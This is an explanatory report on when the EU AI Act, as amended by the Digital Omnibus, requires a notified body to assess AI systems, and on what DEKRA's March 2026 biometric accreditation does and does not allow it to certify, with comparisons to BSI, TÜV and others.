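# DEKRA and the notified-body role under the EU AI Act

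## When does the EU AI Act require an outside body to check an AI system?

DEKRA is a German testing, inspection and certification company, best known in Germany for checking whether cars are roadworthy. It now wants to check AI systems under the EU AI Act, and in March 2026 it announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess biometric AI systems. The Act does not require an outside check for most of the uses it treats as high-risk, which limits how much of this work customers will have to buy.

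### Which systems are high-risk, and what a conformity assessment is

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. The Act bans a few practices, imposes few requirements on most software, and applies its strictest product requirements to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of.

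Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes an exception in Article 6(3): a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider itself decides whether its system qualifies and must document that decision. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

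Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Those requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The simplest form is self-assessment, called "internal control" in the Act. Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the system conforms, without needing an outside review first.

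In a third-party assessment, a body independent of the provider checks the AI system. Where the Act requires this kind of assessment, the assessor must normally be a notified body, which is an assessment body that a member state has designated and notified to the European Commission. DEKRA announced accreditation, which comes before notification and does not replace it. Accreditation is a national accreditation body's formal finding that an assessment body is competent and impartial for a stated scope.

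### Who assesses what under Article 43

Providers assess their own AI systems in every Annex III category except biometrics. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Article 43(2) gives notified bodies no role in these assessments. A provider can pay for an outside review, which DEKRA sells, but the review has no legal effect.

The Commission could change this without a new law. Under Article 43(6), it may require these systems to go through all or part of the notified-body procedure, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would then have three months to object. The testing, inspection and certification (TIC) industry has an interest in that power because it argues for more third-party assessment.

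Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, follow different rules, and DEKRA's accreditation covers these systems. The category includes remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database; biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by physical or behavioural traits; and emotion recognition. It does not include unlocking a phone with one's own face, because that is one-to-one verification.

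The provider of a biometric system may choose between self-assessment and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications are a substitute that the Commission can adopt itself. The provider must go to a notified body, which assesses its quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII, where:

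- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty extends only to the restricted part.

Providers using the Annex VII procedure may choose any notified body, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for the EU's own institutions. In those cases, the market surveillance authority, a public body that usually monitors products already on sale, takes the notified body's place. For EU institutions, this authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. A face-identification system for a police force may therefore well need an outside check that DEKRA cannot provide.

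AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. That assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements and the provider's quality management system. Bodies already notified under a product law may assess the AI too if their existing notification covered certain AI Act requirements, such as those on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a system falls under both a Section A product law and Annex III, the product procedure applies, so an emotion recognition system that is also a medical device follows the medical device procedure.

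A system that has passed any of these assessments needs a new one after a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or a change of intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, including those that occur as a system keeps learning after sale.

### Why one cited standard is not enough

How many biometric systems must be checked by an outside body depends on which standards the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The Commission described the citation process in a reply reproduced by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. It asks the recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if the review is positive, publishes the reference. From then on, under Article 40, anyone who follows the standard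 is presumed to comply with the law, but only with the requirements the standard covers.

The AI standards are very late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the August 2025 deadline set in an updated request. At the time of the note's update, there was one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, and the rest were still in development.

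That standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect under the Act on 14 October, after publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

EN 18286 almost certainly does not free biometric providers from the notified body. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a route to conformity "especially" with Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. But Article 17 is in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the choice in Article 43(1) depends on how the provider demonstrates compliance with Section 2, which sets the requirements for the system itself. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no cited standard for the accuracy of its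 face matching or the quality of its training data. If the position in October 2026 remains unchanged, every new high-risk biometric system for a private customer would need a notified body once the rules apply.

The compulsory market for biometric checks could shrink quickly if the missing standards arrive before the rules take effect. A provider that applies the standards in full may then assess itself, and only providers that apply them in part would have to use a notified body. Some others might still choose one for the certificate. If the standards are late, biometric providers will have to use a notified body until they arrive. This puts a company like DEKRA in an odd position, because its compulsory biometric business depends on standards being missing or incomplete.

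Common specifications would have the same effect as standards. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt them when, for example, the standards organisations have missed their deadline, but only if it also expects no relevant standard to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. In July 2026 the recitals of the Digital Omnibus still listed common specifications as delayed.

The Commission may have cited standards for only some of the Section 2 requirements. For products, Article 43(3) says a manufacturer that skips third-party assessment must have applied standards or specifications "covering all requirements" of Section 2. Article 43(1), on biometrics, has no such phrase, so a provider might argue that applying whatever standards exist is enough. The safer reading is that it is not, because there is no presumption of conformity for a requirement without a standard, but the wording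 leaves room for dispute.

The way the standards are written has itself drawn complaints. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How the Digital Omnibus changed demand

Missing standards were also one of the main reasons for the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. Most of its changes postpone or reduce the demand for outside checks. The high-risk rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later. Until the rules apply, the Act does not require any provider to get a certificate.

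Some AI systems will not need an outside check even after the high-risk rules take effect. Under Article 111(2), the rules do not apply to systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, this exemption applies by type and model. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a face-identification system in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without certification as long as the design stays the same. This rewards getting to market early. It is unclear how much a supplier can update a system before the change becomes "significant", and developers usually update AI software often. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and the authority using it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

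Machinery is now almost entirely outside the AI Act's assessment system. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 43, apply to Section B products. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Outside checks of AI in machines continue under machinery law, and designation under the AI Act does not qualify a body to do them.

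For the products that remain in Section A, lawmakers added that a manufacturer does not have to choose a third-party procedure merely because its product contains high-risk AI. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment, but some product laws, such as the one on toy safety, let the manufacturer skip that assessment if it follows harmonised standards. These products still count as requiring a third-party assessment when their AI is classified, and the manufacturer keeps its choice of procedure. To skip the assessment, however, the manufacturer must also have applied AI standards or common specifications covering all of Section 2. No manufacturer can do this yet, because only EN 18286 has been cited.

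The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component, so fewer AI systems will be high-risk and need a conformity assessment. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product's need for third-party assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk if the only reason for that assessment is something like radio interference.

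The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. There are exceptions, including systems built on a company's own model that are related to Annex I products. If a system the Office supervises is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, Article 75(1e) makes the Office responsible for that assessment. In practice this should mean biometric systems, because they are the only systems outside products for which Article 43 can require a third party.

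The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies designated under the Act, which act on its behalf. It can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs it inadequately. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly. The Act appears to let the Commission choose the body, so a company like DEKRA would need to win the work from the Commission.

### Four products

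Suppose a company launches four new products after the rules have started to apply, so that the exemption for older systems is no help.

| Product | Who must check it | From when |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face-identification system for a stadium | A notified body, unless the provider has applied the necessary standards or common specifications and opts for self-assessment | 2 December 2027 |
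| AI software that looks for tumours in scans | A notified body, as part of the medical device assessment | 2 August 2028 for the AI requirements; device law applies already |
| AI safety component that stops a machine when someone comes too close | Whoever machinery law requires, which for some machine-learning components is a notified body | 20 January 2027 for the Machinery Regulation; by 2 August 2028 for its AI requirements |

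The exception for harmless systems is unlikely to cover the CV-screening tool, because evaluating applicants from their personal data will usually count as profiling. Even so, the Act does not require a notified body to check the tool.

Who assesses the face-identification system depends on the customer as well as the technology. If the provider sells it to a stadium operator (assuming data protection law allows the use), DEKRA could compete for the assessment work once notified. If the system is for the police, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, the application goes to the Commission.

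The tumour software would need a notified body even without the AI Act, because EU medical device law generally puts software that informs a diagnosis in a class that requires one. The Act adds to what that body has to examine.

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers can assess many other safety components themselves before selling them. A model that learned during training but no longer changes once installed does not clearly belong to either group.

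## What does DEKRA sell to companies preparing for the AI Act?

DEKRA sells training, tests, audits of how a company manages its AI, and certification of biometric systems. All of these are optional for now, because no company needs an AI Act certificate before December 2027. The resulting documents are easy to confuse, but only one kind has a formal role in the Act.

### A vehicle inspector that also tests software

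DEKRA began in Berlin in 1925 as a vehicle inspection association. The association, DEKRA e.V., is still the parent of DEKRA SE, which runs the group's business, according to DEKRA's (2023) announcement of an AI partnership. The group is not listed on a stock exchange.

According to DEKRA's *Annual Report* page, revenue in 2025 was €4,441.7 million, 3.4% more than in 2024, and adjusted operating profit was €274.9 million. About 61% of revenue came from Germany, Switzerland and Austria. DEKRA had 48,155 employees at the end of the year and inspects around 34 million vehicles annually.

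DEKRA's Digital & Product Solutions division handles its AI work. In its April results announcement, DEKRA (2026) grouped AI with cybersecurity and functional safety (preventing faults in electronics or software from making a product dangerous) under "Digital Trust", one of three areas in which it wants to grow. The announcement breaks revenue down only by region, so it does not show how much the digital business earns.

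In 2025 DEKRA assessed a Google software component at the highest level of SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. It also sells services for AI in medical devices and road vehicles. This experience should help with the Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity. It less obviously prepares DEKRA to judge whether an emotion recognition system works equally well for people of different ages, and DEKRA has relied on partners for some of its AI testing.

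### How the AI services developed

At the end of 2022, DEKRA founded CertifAI, a joint venture with the accounting and consulting firm PwC Germany and an innovation fund of the city of Hamburg. DEKRA's *Cooperation Partners* page describes CertifAI as a tester and certifier of individual AI products, mainly for the German market. CMS, the law firm that handled the merger clearance, described a broader role in *Way cleared for international certification provider for AI* (2023), in which CertifAI was to "accompany, test and certify" products from development to completion. The Act bans notified bodies from consultancy, which could make it difficult for DEKRA itself to both accompany a product's development and certify it.

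In June 2023 DEKRA launched its "first generation" of AI testing and certification services, along with advice and training on the coming regulation (DEKRA, 2023). Two partnerships supplied testing tools. In April 2023 DEKRA signed an agreement with LatticeFlow, a Zurich company whose software looks for faults in AI models and their data. AIShield, a Bosch start-up, provides technology for testing model security.

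DEKRA (2024) announced the first commercial assessment in January 2024. It was for Migros Bank, a Swiss bank that finances car leases arranged through the online leasing company Gowago. Gowago's AI model predicts what a car will be worth when the lease ends. DEKRA audited the processes for developing, testing, deploying and operating the model, and LatticeFlow did the technical assessment of data quality, robustness and deployment.

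The announcement gives no test results and does not say whether the assessors found faults. The model estimates car values rather than people's creditworthiness, so it would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. The bank's head of risk management wanted an expert audit, and DEKRA also cited an audit-trail requirement from the Swiss financial regulator. This shows some demand for outside checks before the AI Act, but it is weak evidence that DEKRA can assess a high-risk system.

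DEKRA used what it calls its AI Assessment Framework for its part of the work. DEKRA's undated page *Safeguarding AI* says these audits look at the quality of the AI system and its compliance with "upcoming EU regulations". DEKRA can add technical tests based on "the latest ISO standards". The page does not name those standards or list any pass marks, so a buyer cannot tell from it what a system has to achieve.

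In a February 2024 talk at a conference held by the standards organisation ETSI, DEKRA's AI director, Xavier Valero, distinguished between checking a company's processes and testing the AI system itself (Valero, 2024, *Future Conformity Assessments for AI Safety and Security*). An auditor can check the processes against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Testing the system means measuring properties such as accuracy, bias or robustness, and requires access to the model and its data. The right tests depend heavily on the product and the sector.

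Valero wanted certification to combine both kinds of evidence, with a readiness assessment beforehand and regular surveillance afterwards, but said the schemes for this still had to be developed. According to one slide, ISO/IEC 42001 would become the standard for AI quality management systems, but EN 18286 took that role for the purposes of the Act.

By autumn 2024 DEKRA was presenting itself as a future assessor under the Act. In September it signed the AI Pact, a voluntary Commission initiative in which companies commit to preparing for the new rules. The following month, *A New Law Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Geiger, 2024), an article on DEKRA's website, quoted Elija Leib, a DEKRA policy manager in Brussels, who called the company "perfectly equipped" to assess conformity. Leib found the timetable "pretty tight". Member states had until August 2025 to decide who would notify assessment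 bodies, and the high-risk rules were due a year later. The Digital Omnibus has since eased that timetable.

Geiger also wrote that the Act requires a certified body to assess conformity before an AI system goes on the market. The article had just cited software for selecting job applicants as an example of a high-risk system, but providers assess such software themselves, without an outside body. A company that relied on the article could easily conclude that it had to buy an assessment.

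DEKRA (2025) announced in November 2025 that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American accreditation body, had accredited its US company, DEKRA Certification, Inc., to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The group was already advertising this certification in September 2025. The accreditation for biometric AI, which DEKRA (2026) announced in March 2026, came from a different body and covers a different kind of assessment.

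DEKRA's main page on the Act now centres on biometric systems. The undated page, DEKRA's *EU AI Act Accreditation*, offers three services:

- training on subjects such as risk management, data governance, human oversight and technical documentation;
- testing for accuracy, bias, robustness, cybersecurity and data quality, and of safeguards such as logging;
- certification, which includes a review of the provider's risk management system, quality management system and technical documentation.

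The page still gives the old deadline of 2 August 2026 for biometric systems. It also offers to support customers through "EU AI Act accreditation", which only assessment bodies can obtain.

DEKRA also runs online events. *How can we Match Innovation with Regulation Through the EU AI Act?* was a free panel on risk classification and voluntary frameworks. *Building Trustworthy AI* was a webinar on ISO/IEC 42001, whose hosts included a DEKRA marketing manager and the vice president who sells its audits in North America. These events are probably useful introductions, but DEKRA also uses them to sell its services.

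### What each document is worth

| Document | What the assessor examines | Against which text | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness or gap assessment | How far a company or system is from meeting a set of requirements | ISO/IEC 42001 or the Act, depending on the contract | None |
| Test report | Measured properties of one AI system | Technical standards or agreed criteria | None by itself, but the provider can use it as evidence |
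| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | None |
| Certificate under Annex VII of the Act | The technical documentation of one high-risk system, alongside the provider's quality management system | The AI Act | Required before sale or use if the provider must go to a notified body |

A customer ordering a readiness assessment should check which standard or law it is based on. The readiness and gap assessments in the November 2025 announcement measure a company against ISO/IEC 42001. They may reveal missing policies or unclear responsibilities, but they do not establish whether a provider's product meets the Act. A review under the AI Assessment Framework comes closer to doing so because it includes compliance with EU rules.

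The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include test reports in their technical documentation, whether they assess themselves or go to a notified body. A provider of CV-screening software could pay DEKRA to measure bias in the software, then include the report in its documentation. The provider would still have to carry out the self-assessment and take responsibility for the result.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the service DEKRA describes in most detail. According to its September 2025 brochure, DEKRA's *Certification Services AI, Cyber and Information Security*, the process runs as follows:

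1. The customer applies, and DEKRA reviews the scope, industry and complexity of its operations before they sign a contract.
2. In the Stage 1 audit, DEKRA reviews documents and points out likely problems.
3. In the Stage 2 audit, auditors interview staff and watch processes, usually on site, to see whether practice matches the documents.
4. The auditors write a report. For a minor non-conformity, the customer can correct the problem and submit a plan, and DEKRA usually checks at the next audit whether the customer has carried it out.
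5. A DEKRA certification body, which the brochure calls independent, reviews the report and decides whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a full audit before it expires. DEKRA's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems* page adds that successful customers receive a DEKRA seal.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves a real audit, but of the organisation rather than its AI systems. A company could have clear responsibilities and well-kept risk registers and still sell a face-identification system that makes too many errors. DEKRA says certification shows "regulatory readiness", which is true only in a loose sense. The standard is not harmonised under the Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

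Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" if the system meets the requirements. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. DEKRA promises on its page an "EU Certificate of Conformity" after a successful assessment, which is not the name the Act uses. If DEKRA means the Annex VII certificate, it can issue one only as a notified body, and the page mentions accreditation but not notification. Providers considering signing up now may want to ask which document they will get.

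### What competitors offer

TÜV SÜD, a Munich testing company, was clearer about this when it launched a voluntary conformity certificate in November 2025. The certificate confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, and the service includes a review of the technical documentation. TÜV SÜD says the certificate does not replace the declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE marking. Buyers and their customers still need to read the scope closely, because a certificate covering "some" requirements could leave out the difficult ones. TÜV SÜD also overstates the law in its announcement, as does the article on DEKRA's website, by saying that AI in higher risk classes must go to a notified body.

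TÜV SÜD's offer is also more specific than DEKRA's for systems outside biometrics. DEKRA offers on its general AI services page to help ensure that systems comply with "industry standards and the upcoming AI regulations", but the page does not describe a certificate for an individual product.

BSI, the British standards and certification company, competes with DEKRA more directly. In October 2026 it launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). DEKRA therefore has competition in the biometric market despite its early accreditation, even before outside checks become compulsory.

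The TÜV companies are also working together on a certification programme. Their association announced on 26 November 2026 that the programme would begin regular operation in 2027 (TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). It is meant to show which quality and safety requirements an AI system meets in a particular use, so it is closer to a product test than to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege. According to *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026), there will be three different tests, and the organisers plan to use the pilot results to finish the criteria.

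TÜV Austria already has a scheme, TRUSTED AI, which it developed with the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and Johannes Kepler University Linz. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) presents it as a way for companies to get a system certified now. The French company Bureau Veritas sells something closer to a readiness assessment. Its *Responsible AI Assessment* starts with a document review, then tests properties such as robustness and explainability, and ends with an audit of the organisation's practices.

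DEKRA is linked to another voluntary label through CertifAI. The joint venture is working with TÜV AI.Lab, PwC Germany and others on a minimum quality standard for AI in the German MISSION KI initiative, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*. With this many labels, buyers may find it hard to know what each one proves, particularly if the criteria are not public.

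### Customers and prices

DEKRA's service pages and announcements give no prices for AI services. The brochure says only that the contract sets the audit fees, after DEKRA has assessed the size of the customer's task. The pages and announcements also don't say how many customers the AI services have. The only AI assessment customer they name is Migros Bank, and that work was finished by January 2024. The April 2026 results name Google as the customer for a security assessment, but list the AI accreditations without naming anyone who has used them.

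Demand for ISO/IEC 42001 in general is better documented. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate for four of its AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later. DEKRA has strong competition for such customers. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, holds accreditation for the standard from the Dutch Accreditation Council. BSI, which already had Dutch accreditation, announced British accreditation in the same month as DEKRA's ANAB accreditation (BSI, 2025) and added ANAB accreditation the following March (BSI, 2026).

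The TÜV association says 73% of respondents to its own AI survey consider voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. That result doesn't show how many companies will pay for them. In the Migros Bank announcement, LatticeFlow's chief executive, Petar Tsankov, spoke of "remarkable growth in demand" for AI assessments during 2023 but gave no figures.

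## Is DEKRA a notified body under the AI Act, and what would it check?

DEKRA's public statements show that it holds an accreditation for biometric AI systems, but they don't show that it is a notified body. Only a notified body can issue the certificates that some biometric providers will need.

### What DEKRA and BSI announced

On 10 March 2026, DEKRA announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council (Raad voor Accreditatie, RvA) had accredited it for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. DEKRA called itself the first certification body with such an accreditation under the Act and said it was "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. Trade press coverage, such as Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high-risk biometric systems under AI Act*, repeated the claim but attributed it to DEKRA.

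Two weeks later, on 24 March, BSI (2026) announced an accreditation from the same council for the same three types of system. DEKRA may well have been first, but its lead was short. BSI described its accreditation as "temporary", a word DEKRA did not use.

A company may need accreditation to become a notified body, but until it is one, it cannot do the work that accreditors would normally watch. Article 74 of the RvA's *Policy rule Accreditations* (2025) therefore lets the RvA grant a temporary accreditation after its usual checks, without watching that work. The RvA later attends the company's first assessment and examines the file. If it is satisfied, it converts the temporary accreditation into a regular one.

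For an ordinary first accreditation of a product certifier, RvA's *Accreditation of certification bodies for products, processes and services (EN-ISO/IEC17065)* (2025) requires the council to watch at least one assessment per product group. Temporary accreditation omits this step. It is good evidence that a company has suitable staff and procedures, but it doesn't show that anyone has seen the company assess a face-identification system properly.

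DEKRA's accreditation is probably temporary too, because it faced the same obstacle as BSI, at the same council and in the same month. Customers can check on the RvA's website, which publishes the scope of each accreditation. The scope document must state clearly if the accreditation is temporary.

Anyone checking DEKRA's status with the RvA would first need to know which DEKRA company to look up, because each RvA accreditation covers a single legal entity and DEKRA did not name one. The most likely one is DEKRA Certification B.V. in Arnhem, which already holds RvA accreditation C001 for product certification, according to DEKRA's list of its Dutch accreditations. In June 2026 the list had no entry for the AI Act, but DEKRA refers readers to the RvA for current details, so the missing entry is only weak evidence that the company lacks that accreditation.

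C001 is based, as one would expect, on ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body, report in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers this standard for assessments under Annex VII, because assessors examine technical documentation as well as a management system. According to its *Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025), the RvA treats the association's preferences as binding. In September 2025 the AI Act was not yet among the laws for which the RvA accredited future notified bodies, so the RvA must have added it within the next six months.

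A temporary accreditation lasts only one year, so BSI's should expire around 24 March 2027, more than eight months before any biometric provider needs a certificate. By then BSI would have to become a notified body, find a customer willing to be assessed early, and complete the assessment while the RvA observes. If the RvA does not finish its check in time, the accreditation expires automatically, and Article 74 does not provide for an extension. DEKRA would face a similar deadline if its accreditation is temporary. The RvA wrote these rules before the Digital Omnibus postponed the need for certificates, so it may have to adapt them.

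### From accreditation to notification

Articles 28 to 35 of the AI Act (European Union, *Verordening (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024, in Dutch) set out the remaining steps. An assessment body applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, which for DEKRA Certification B.V. would be the Netherlands. The body describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it wants to cover, and attaches its accreditation certificate. A body without a certificate can submit other evidence of its competence.

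The authority checks whether the applicant meets the requirements of Article 31, which include legal personality, competent staff, liability insurance and independence. If it does, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The body may start work if nobody objects; otherwise, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether it may.

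Accreditation therefore speeds up notification, but a public authority still has to make the decision. Under Annex XIV, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, only designated bodies "may carry out conformity assessments", and only for the types of AI system in their designation. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) gives the same explanation in *Notification*. DEKRA went too far in calling itself "authorized" on the basis of its accreditation. It may have meant only that the RvA had found it competent, but a customer could easily conclude that DEKRA was ready to issue the legally required certificate.

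Until it becomes a notified body, DEKRA can still assess a system voluntarily. If it does so under its accreditation, RvA rules allow its statement to express justified trust that the system meets the legal requirements, but not to declare that the system complies with the law.

Annex XIV also contains the codes that define what a notified body may assess. There are three for biometrics:

- AIB 0201 for remote biometric identification;
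- AIB 0202 for biometric categorisation;
- AIB 0203 for emotion recognition.

Authorities can combine these with codes for the underlying technology. A face-identification system would normally fall under AIB 0201 and AIH 0204, the code for machine learning that processes images and video. Software that infers emotions from a caller's voice would need AIB 0203 and AIH 0202, the code for signals and audio. A separate code, AIH 0301, covers generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models. DEKRA listed the three biometric uses in its announcement but no technologies, so its eventual designation could be narrower than the announcement suggests.

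The Commission gives every notified body an identification number and lists these bodies and their activities in its NANDO database. An entry there for a DEKRA company under the AI Act would settle DEKRA's status, which is otherwise unconfirmed. DEKRA mentions neither a notification nor an identification number under the Act in its March announcement or on its page about the Act. In September 2026 BSI still described itself as "an accredited certification body" for biometric AI. Companies usually advertise a notification when they get one, so this suggests that neither company had been notified when it wrote those texts, but does not prove it.

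Progress also depends on the Dutch state. *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes a proposed Dutch implementing act with eight market surveillance authorities, two of them coordinating. Designating assessment bodies is a separate task, and the Netherlands needs a notifying authority to do it. Neither DEKRA nor BSI named one when announcing its accreditation. The AI Act allows a country to leave the assessment and monitoring of applicants to its accreditation body, a role that would suit the RvA.

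An accredited Dutch company cannot become a notified body until an authority has the power to designate it. DEKRA could apply in another country through one of its other companies, but that company would need its own accreditation or other evidence of competence.

### AI in medical devices

DEKRA is already a notified body for medical devices, which gives it a second way into AI Act work. Its German company, DEKRA Certification GmbH, is notified for both medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, according to GMP Publishing's *Dekra becomes first notified body according to IVDR*. Its Dutch company also lists notified-body work in this field.

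Under Article 43(3), DEKRA may therefore assess the AI in such devices even before it is designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities checked four of the requirements in Article 31 when they approved its existing notification. Two concern independence, including the ban on consultancy. The other two concern professional competence and having enough qualified staff, including people who know the relevant types of AI and data. A body notified years ago may struggle to show that anyone checked its AI expertise at the time.

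According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, this interim power also ends about six months before providers need it. It lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028, but the AI requirements for medical devices do not apply until August 2028. The article itself only requires bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 and gives no end date for the power, so a body that applied on time could argue that it may continue while it waits for a decision. An article prevails over a recital if the two conflict, but DEKRA would be safer getting the full designation before August 2028.

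The Omnibus makes that somewhat easier. Where the product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. A body designated under several Section A product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result covers all of those laws. Lawmakers had reason to hurry, because the association of medical device notified bodies warned in October 2025 of a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

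The assessment of AI in products has also become more demanding. Jacobs and colleagues, who studied the Act before the Omnibus, found that several product procedures did not include an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system. The amended Article 43(3) requires this audit and later surveillance. None of this would allow DEKRA to certify a stadium's face-identification system, because the system is not a medical device and DEKRA would need a designation with the right biometric code.

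### How DEKRA would assess a face-identification system

Suppose that DEKRA has become a notified body, and that a company wants to sell stadiums a system that picks out banned visitors from camera images. Under Annex VII, the assessment would run as follows:

1. The provider applies to DEKRA. It submits the documentation of its quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system, and declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
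2. DEKRA assesses the quality management system. This covers the provider's procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.
3. DEKRA examines the technical documentation. It would look at how the system works, where the face images came from, how often the system makes mistakes and for whom, and how people supervise it. For remote identification, the design must normally allow at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
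4. Where relevant, DEKRA gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, but only as far as it needs this for the assessment. The provider can arrange the access remotely.
5. DEKRA can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
6. DEKRA can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request, and only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply.
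7. DEKRA issues the certificate or refuses it with detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Despite the limit on model access, DEKRA can learn a lot about a face-identification system by running it on new images and counting the errors. It would need the parameters mainly to find out why the system fails.

Deciding how many errors are too many is harder, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum error rate. If the system wrongly flags one visitor in 10,000, it will flag about five innocent people at every match with 50,000 visitors. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what staff do after a flag and on whether the errors fall mostly on one group.

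A harmonised standard could help with such decisions, but there is no cited standard for accuracy yet. The notified body must still decide, because RvA's general rules for notified bodies require them to judge a product against the legal requirements even if the manufacturer has not used harmonised standards. Two competent bodies could reach different conclusions about the same system.

Notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse, which should make it harder for a provider to hide a refusal and apply to another body. They must also have a procedure for providers to appeal decisions.

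For Annex III systems, a certificate is valid for at most four years, and the notified body can renew it after a reassessment. For AI in Annex I products, the maximum is five years. While a certificate is valid, DEKRA would periodically audit the quality management system, with access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. It could also retest the certified system during these audits. The Act does not set a frequency for the audits.

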